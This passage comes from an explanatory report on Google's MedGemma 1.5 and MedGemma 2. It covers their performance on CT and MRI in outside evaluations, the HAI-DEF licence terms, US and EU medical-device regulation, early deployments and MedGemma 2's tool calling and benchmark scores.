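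A 2D encoder can do well on CT when developers train the system for CT scans. CT-SSG, which came close to VoxelFM's 3D encoder on CT-RATE, encodes three neighbouring slices at a time with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Myronenko and colleagues also describe Resolution Meets Reduction, which is more similar to MedGemma. It joins a frozen slice encoder to Gemma 3 4B, the base model of MedGemma 1.5. Its developers trained it on 22,590 CT-RATE studies, and the findings in its reports reached an F1 of 49.5%, compared with 43% for VoxelFM and 59% for NV-Reason-CT.

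Unlike MedGemma 1.5, these systems were all trained on CT-RATE, and their developers used slightly different versions of the test. Still, their results suggest that MedGemma's low score on CT-RATE is due more to its training than to encoding slices separately.

### Other language models on unfamiliar chest scans

RadFM and M3D-LaMed are the fairest comparisons for MedGemma 1.5 on CT-RATE, because they too answer questions in words and were not trained on that collection. In the test by Myronenko and colleagues, M3D-LaMed got a macro F1 of 30.5%, MedGemma 1.5 got 30.3% and RadFM got 21.5%. MedGemma 1.5 therefore did no better than M3D-LaMed, a model from 2024, although Google had trained MedGemma 1.5 on more than twice as many CT studies. The test may understate M3D-LaMed's performance, because its developers had trained it on scans already converted to pictures and NVIDIA had to adapt the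 raw volumes for it.

ClinFusion, which combines 2D and 3D encoders, scored 44.2% in its 8-billion-parameter version and 37.4% in its 32-billion-parameter version. Training on CT-RATE gave both versions an advantage, but the larger version's lower score shows that a bigger language model doesn't necessarily help.

M3D-LaMed's score, like MedGemma's, is about what a program could get by answering "yes" to every question, so it is weak evidence that the model can read a scan. Even when a model's F1 is low, its encoder may still have detected the disease. VoxelFM's developers took the encoders out of RadFM and M3D-LaMed and trained a classifier on each, using CT-RATE's labels. RadFM's F1 doubled to 43.3%, and M3D-LaMed's rose to 42.6%. The encoders had captured useful information that the complete models failed to turn into correct answers. MedGemma 1.5 may have the same problem. A developer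 who needs only yes-or-no results could check by training a small classifier on its image tokens.

### A Mayo Clinic test of CT and brain MRI

Erickson and Salehi (2026), of the Mayo Clinic's AI laboratory, tested MedGemma 1.5 in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*. They asked the model to choose one lettered option and recorded the probability it gave to every option. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well these probabilities rank the cases, even if the model's answers are wrong.

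They took a slice every 5 mm, up to 48 per scan, and sent each one as a separate request instead of using Google's volume input. They showed every CT slice in two windows, one for the lungs and one for soft tissue. To get one result per scan, they used the highest probability from any slice for the CT findings and the average over all slices for MRI. The test therefore measures only how well MedGemma reads single slices and doesn't show whether it can connect them.

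The other models in the table are Qwen3.8-27B, a general model; Clef, a version of Qwen adapted to choose between fixed options; and d1, a smaller model of the same kind as Clef. Clef and d1 return a probability for each option instead of choosing a letter. The X-ray and report tasks don't involve 3D scans.

| Task | Cases | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3.8-27B | Clef 27B | d1 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
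| 18 findings on chest CT | 100 | 0.707 | 0.668 | 0.749 | 0.615 |
| Severity of motion artefacts on brain MRI | 436 | 0.821 | 0.709 | 0.625 | 0.702 |
| Type of brain MRI sequence | 400 | 0.495 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.797 |
| Tubes and lines on chest X-rays (2D) | 500 | 0.689 | 0.766 | 0.812 | 0.534 |
| 18 findings in written CT reports (text) | 1,000 | 0.934 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.951 |

The chest CT result is good for a model of this size. An AUC of 0.707 means that, given one scan with a finding and one without, MedGemma assigned the higher probability to the scan with the finding about 71% of the time. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose Google model almost eight times as large, scored 0.732. With only 100 scans, that difference is too small to show which model is better.

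MedGemma's actual answers were much less useful. Only 52% were correct, while a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 83% of the time. The rule for combining slices probably explains part of this, because a single false alarm makes the whole scan positive. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of slices and the errors were independent, it would flag about 62% of healthy scans with 48 slices:

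$$1 - 0.98^{48} \approx 0.62$$

MedGemma's accuracy on the CT findings was about 57% when healthy and affected scans are weighted equally. That is close to the 61% on Google's own balanced CT test, which used different scans, the full volume input and patient histories.

MedGemma could usually find the same 18 conditions in a written report, with an AUC of 0.934 (last row of the table), so it has little trouble with the medical terms. Instead, it has difficulty recognising the conditions on the scan.

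On the brain MRI scans blurred by patients' movement, MedGemma had the best AUC of the five models. But it labelled 93% of the scans "severe", including most with little or no motion. Its accuracy was 51%, barely above the 45% it would have got by choosing "severe" every time. A hospital could make better use of MedGemma's ranking of the scans by using a few labelled scans to set its own thresholds. Erickson and Salehi recommend such local calibration for every model they tested.

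The failure on MRI sequences is more worrying. Each question offered four types: T1, T1 with an injected contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR, a sequence that darkens the normal fluid around the brain. There were 100 volumes of each, and MedGemma chose T1 with contrast for 399 of the 400. A bias toward one option could explain those answers, but it can't explain the AUC, which showed that MedGemma's probabilities separated the sequences no better than chance. Qwen also had a strong bias and never chose FLAIR, yet its probabilities still separated the sequences almost perfectly.

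This matters because Google's own MRI prompts don't name the sequence. The test images came from BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans with the skull removed, which may be unlike the scans MedGemma was trained on. MedGemma might also do better with several sequences of the same brain in one prompt. Until someone tests that, developers should label the sequences themselves.

In the 2D tests, MedGemma did fairly well on breathing tubes, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.96 for different positions, but it and the other four models were near chance at judging the position of central venous catheters. MedGemma also answered "yes" to 57% of the X-ray questions, although the average label applied to only 13% of the images.

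### Comparing brain scans over time

*Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) is one of the few outside studies to use MedGemma 1.5's volume input on MRI. It presents BrainDiff, a system that compares a patient's new brain MRI with an earlier one and writes a report on what has changed. The researchers used MedGemma 1.5 without fine-tuning, gave it up to 85 axial slices per query as separate images, and rescaled each volume's brightness as Google does. For MedGemma 27B and Qwen3-VL-8B, they arranged 48 slices into large composite images.

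BrainDiff scored higher than all the released models at both sites in the study. The result is unfavourable for MedGemma 1.5 but not surprising. BrainDiff's developers built it for this task and also designed the measure of change used to score it. Google has published results for comparing chest X-rays over time, but not for comparing MRI scans. The slice limit may also lower MedGemma 1.5's score, since if two examinations share one query, each gets at most about 42 slices, divided among all its sequences.

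### Does the model use the images?

Google's internal CT and MRI scores don't show how much the model relies on the patient histories in the prompt. Erickson and Salehi's CT test used no histories and the same questions for every scan. MedGemma 1.5 could rank the scans only by using the images, so its AUC of 0.707 is good evidence that it gets some information from them. But the test doesn't show how the model responds when a prompt contains both a scan and a suggestive history.

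An experiment on the previous generation of MedGemma shows why that needs its own test. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) examined how vision-language models make predictions about patients from tables of data, with and without brain scans. On data from FOR2107, a German study of mood disorders, MedGemma 27B had an F1 of 46.7% with the tables alone. When the researchers added a passage that mentioned MRI but included no image, the F1 rose to 58.2%. The passage contained no evidence about the patient, so the increase came from the wording.

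The 27-billion-parameter model belongs to MedGemma 1. The study's 4-billion-parameter model, which found almost none of the positive cases once the prompt included an image, appears to be from the same generation. Neither result applies directly to MedGemma 1.5. But a developer who gets a higher score after adding scans to a prompt should also test the new wording without the scans, because the wording alone could explain the gain.

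## Licence, medical-device rules, early uses and MedGemma 2

Anyone can download MedGemma 1.5 and MedASR for free and build a commercial product on them. A product that reads scans for diagnosis will normally need a regulator's approval, because the US and the EU both treat such software as a medical device. Most of the early uses Google has publicised involve text, and Google describes none of them as reading CT or MRI volumes.

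### What "open" means here

When Google announced HAI-DEF in November 2024, it wrote that it was "open-sourcing" the models, but its *Frequently asked questions* now calls them "open-weight, not open-source". The second description is right, because Google publishes the parameters but not all the code that produced them, and its licence restricts what people may do with the models, which an open-source licence can't do. Only the accompanying code, such as the tutorials, is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

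Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) let people use, modify and share the models under several conditions. The main one for medical products reads: "You must, when applicable, seek Health Regulatory Authorization from the relevant Health Regulatory Authority." It applies to anyone who copies the model or distributes it, including as an online service. The authorisation can be for research, marketing or "Clinical Use", which the terms define as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, even within a research study. Whether authorisation is required depends on local law.

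Another clause forbids "any use that could cause a Health Regulatory Authority to deem Google" the manufacturer of a medical device. The manufacturer is responsible to the regulator for a product's safety. A start-up that marketed its scan reader as Google's AI radiologist would risk breaching this clause.

Google can end the licence if a user breaks the terms, or if it reasonably decides that a regulator may treat Google as the manufacturer because of what the user is doing. The user must then delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions. The licence also incorporates Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which Google reserves the right to update. Under Apache 2.0, the licence of the rival model Hulu-Med, users who keep to the conditions don't risk losing the right to use the model or having the rules change.

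The terms also cover models that learn from MedGemma. If a hospital uses MedGemma to label 50,000 reports, then trains a smaller model on those labels to perform like MedGemma, Google's terms apply to the smaller model. They don't apply to the labels themselves or to transcripts from MedASR.

Google supplies the models without any warranty. Users agree to cover Google's legal costs and damages if their use of a model injures someone, unless the law prohibits this.

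### Who has to show that a product works

Golden and Mahvar write that all outputs are preliminary and need independent verification. Google leaves the evaluation to developers, gives no regulatory advice and doesn't offer a hosted version for people to try.

Google supplies MedGemma 1.5, which can read CT scans, as a component and says its answers aren't meant to inform a diagnosis directly. A developer can turn it into a diagnostic product by giving it a specific purpose, adapting it, testing it and getting it approved. The disclaimer probably also protects Google, since the law classifies software largely by its maker's intended use.

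Suppose a hospital wants a tool that flags bleeding on head CTs. It would first have to settle which patients and scanners the tool is for, then fine-tune the model and fix the version. After that it needs a test on its own scans, with labels that radiologists have checked. If the true detection rate is about 95% and the hospital wants to measure it to within 3 percentage points, the number of scans with bleeding that it needs is

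$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.03^2} \approx 203$$

If 5% of its head CTs show bleeding, that takes about 4,000 consecutive scans. The hospital must also measure false alarms, check that the tool works for different groups of patients, and keep monitoring the tool once doctors start using it.

For many such tasks, Google recommends simpler models than MedGemma. It tells developers not to deploy a language model "for its novelty", because most clinical workflows need a prediction, which a small classifier can make at lower cost. The CT-RATE results support this advice, since the best trained classifiers scored nearly twice as high as MedGemma 1.5.

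### US rules: scans and text are treated differently

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software intended for diagnosis or treatment. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
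- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A product that uses MedGemma to read CT scans fails the first criterion, however accurate it is and even if a radiologist checks every answer.

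The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and re-issued it on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. The guidance couldn't have freed image-reading software from the device rules, because the image criterion is in the statute. The law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies whose software interprets images to "expect medical device oversight".

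The table applies the statute to some possible products. The FDA would judge a real product by its exact purpose and claims.

| Product | Analyses a medical image? | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Flags bleeding on head CTs | Yes | Medical device |
| Compares two chest X-rays | Yes | Medical device |
| Drafts a diagnosis from a pathology slide | Yes | Medical device |
| Answers doctors' questions from guidelines | No | Exempt if it meets the other three criteria |
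| Advises patients by text message | No | Outside this exemption |
| Transcribes a doctor's dictation | No | Probably not a device if it only transcribes |

A company with a moderate-risk device usually files a 510(k) submission to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can go through a separate process called De Novo. Either way, the company has to state an intended use. A company starting from MedGemma would have to limit that use to a few defined tasks, because "answers any question about any scan" would be very hard to test.

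### EU rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no equivalent exemption for software that works on text. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool for detecting brain haemorrhages could be in class III, because missing one can be fatal. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in any of these classes before they go on sale.

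A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients may not need to go through a notified body. The regulation lets health institutions make devices for their own use if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. The devices must still meet the general safety requirements, and the institution can't transfer them to another organisation.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties. If an AI medical device needs a notified body's assessment, the Act classes it as high-risk, and the company has to manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that its data are suitable. The last duty may be difficult for companies that build on MedGemma, since they can't inspect the private collections that supply much of its training data.

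An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Medical Device Regulation already applies.

### Early uses, mostly of text

On the day Google released MedGemma 1.5, Golden and Mahvar published two examples of organisations using MedGemma, so both organisations had probably started with an earlier version.

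The first is askCPG, which the company Qmed Asia built to answer questions using more than 150 Malaysian clinical guidelines. Malaysia's health ministry said askCPG had made the guidelines more practical for daily work. An extension that uses MedGemma to process medical images was "especially well-received" in pilots, but Golden and Mahvar don't say which kinds of images it accepts. They also give no figures on how often askCPG is right or whether it changes treatment. Users' approval is a weak substitute for such figures, because a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar guideline may not notice a wrong answer.

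Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration used MedGemma to extract data from the text of more than 30,000 pathology reports. The agency then analysed patients' condition before lung cancer surgery to help inform policy. This kind of analysis can tolerate some errors. If the model misread 2% of the reports, about 600 records would be wrong, but random errors on that scale might barely change a national average. Systematic errors, such as regularly misreading one large hospital's wording, would distort the results more. Golden and Mahvar report neither an error rate nor any effect on policy.

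*Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), an article about MedGemma 2 in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), describes two more uses of MedGemma. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is using it with other open Google models to develop and evaluate tools for outpatient triage and skin screening. In Tanzania, Jacaranda Health has fine-tuned MedGemma so that its maternal-care service works in local languages. Women report symptoms by text message and receive advice that nurses have approved. The article gives no results for either project.

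Google also ran the MedGemma Impact Challenge on the data-science site Kaggle, with $100,000 in prizes. More than 850 teams took part, and Google announced the winners on 26 March 2026. They included EpiCast, for detecting disease outbreaks in West Africa; Sunny, for tracking skin health; and FieldScreen AI, for tuberculosis screening. Google's notice describes what the tools are for but gives no test results. Winning the hackathon is good evidence that these teams built something promising in a few weeks, but it doesn't show that their tools are safe to use on patients.

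Downloads show interest in the models but don't measure how much the models are used in patient care. According to 自由時報, the MedGemma family has passed 10 million downloads and has more than 60,000 users, over 1,000 derived models and more than 2,000 research publications that mention it. If those users made all the downloads, each has downloaded a model about 167 times on average. Automated systems that download a new copy each time they start probably account for much of that.

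### MedGemma 2

Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. Mohta and Golden call it Google's most advanced open model for health AI. It comes in two sizes, both built on Gemma 4.

| | MedGemma 1.5 4B | MedGemma 2 E4B | MedGemma 2 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 26B |
| Parameters | 4 billion | About 4 billion "effective" | 25.2 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active per token |
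| Memory at 16 bits per parameter | 6.4 GB for the weights alone | About 18 GB | About 58 GB |
| Intended hardware | A single graphics card, or less | Phones, tablets and laptops | Hospital servers and private clouds |

The 26B model is a mixture of experts, which means that parts of it are split into many small networks (the experts) and it selects a few of them to process each token. It therefore needs roughly as much computing per token as a 4-billion-parameter model, but all 25.2 billion parameters have to be in memory because the next token may use different experts. Google recommends a graphics processor with at least 80 GB of memory.

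The "E" in E4B stands for "effective". The count of 4 billion parameters leaves out large lookup tables, so the model needs 18 GB rather than the 8 GB you'd expect. A compressed version, which stores parameters in 4 or 8 bits, takes 4 to 5 GB and can run on a phone.

*Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports a speed of 18.2 tokens per second on a Pixel 11 Pro, so a 200-token answer would take about 11 seconds to write. The phone first has to process the question and any images, which could take much longer for a scan with many slices. Google hasn't published accuracy scores for the compressed version, so developers can't assume it is as accurate as the full one.

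### How tool use works

MedGemma 2's main new ability is tool calling. Earlier versions could be connected to other software, but Google has trained MedGemma 2 to write requests for information in a fixed format. The developer's software carries out each request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. MedGemma 2 can write queries in SQL, a database language, or for FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. It can also write short programs for calculations and cite passages from guidelines that the developer supplies.

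For example, a doctor might ask whether a patient's kidneys can cope with a drug. One common estimate of kidney function for men, the Cockcroft–Gault formula, is

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}$$

with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. The model requests the patient's record, which shows that he is 70 years old, weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4. It then writes a program for the formula, and the hospital's software runs it and returns 50 millilitres per minute. The program will get the arithmetic right, but it can't detect a bad input. If the model copied the creatinine level as 14, the program would return 5, which suggests kidney failure.

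The table shows Google's scores in percent, taken from 自由時報. MedAgentBench tests models on multi-step tasks such as looking up records and placing orders, and MedCalc-Bench Verified tests them on clinical calculations.

| Test | Gemma 4 E4B | MedGemma 2 E4B | Gemma 4 26B | MedGemma 2 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 48.7 | 53.3 | 81.3 | 86.3 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 37.9 | 59.1 | 66.2 | 72.8 |

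Medical training helped most with the small model's calculations. On MedAgentBench, it added only about 5 points to either model. Size matters far more there, since the 26B model fails about one task in seven and E4B fails nearly half. A doctor should confirm any order that either model prepares, and E4B looks too unreliable for multi-step work on records unless the developer trains it further. Answering questions from supplied medical sources is a much easier job and a more realistic one for a phone, and both models scored above 94% on it in an internal test.

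Faisal points out that Gemma 4 is under Apache 2.0, while MedGemma 2 is under the HAI-DEF terms. A company worried about Google ending its licence could start from Gemma 4 26B instead, which scores about 5 points lower on MedAgentBench and 7 points lower on MedCalc-Bench. The company would still need the same regulatory approval.

### Is it better than MedGemma 1.5?

The small MedGemma 2 scores 82.3% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 69.1% for MedGemma 1.5, according to Redacción Médica. That means about 168 more correct answers, or 43% fewer errors. Its score is within 3 points of the old 27-billion-parameter MedGemma's.

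Google's training data for MedGemma 2 includes CT and MRI, along with ultrasound, heart tracings and videos of surgery. But 自由時報 and Faisal report only text and tool-use scores, which don't show how well a model reads scans. For example, MedGemma 1.5 was behind Qwen3 VL on most text tests but well ahead of it on MRI. A developer who wants to switch should look for MedGemma 2's scores on the tests where MedGemma 1.5 got 61% for CT and 65% for MRI, or run both MedGemma versions on the same local scans.

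### Who should still use the older models

MedGemma 1.5 still makes sense for a team that has already adapted and validated it. Switching to a new model would mean repeating the validation and, for an approved device, perhaps making another submission to the regulator. MedGemma 1.5 also needs less memory than MedGemma 2 at full precision. Google suggests a 24 GB graphics card for it, but that assumes an 8,192-token context, and an 85-slice CT scan alone takes up 21,760 tokens. Developers working with 3D scans should measure memory use on full-length inputs before buying hardware.

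MedGemma 2 is the better starting point for a new text-only project. For a new project on 3D scans, MedGemma 1.5 at least has published scores and outside tests, so it is a useful baseline even if the team later chooses another model.

The case for still using MedASR is stronger. MedGemma 2 E4B can transcribe dictation itself, so developers no longer need a separate model for that job. But according to 自由時報, E4B accepts only recorded audio and can't transcribe live speech or listen continuously during a consultation. MedASR can produce text while the doctor is speaking. Its parameters also take up only about 0.2 GB at 16 bits, around a twentieth of the size of the compressed E4B.

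The launch coverage by 自由時報 and Faisal includes no word error rate for E4B's transcription, so it is unclear which model is more accurate. Like Whisper, E4B writes text one token at a time, so it could in principle get stuck in the same kind of loop. A clinic that transcribes recordings in batches could run both models on a few hours of its own dictation and count the errors in drug names, doses and negations.
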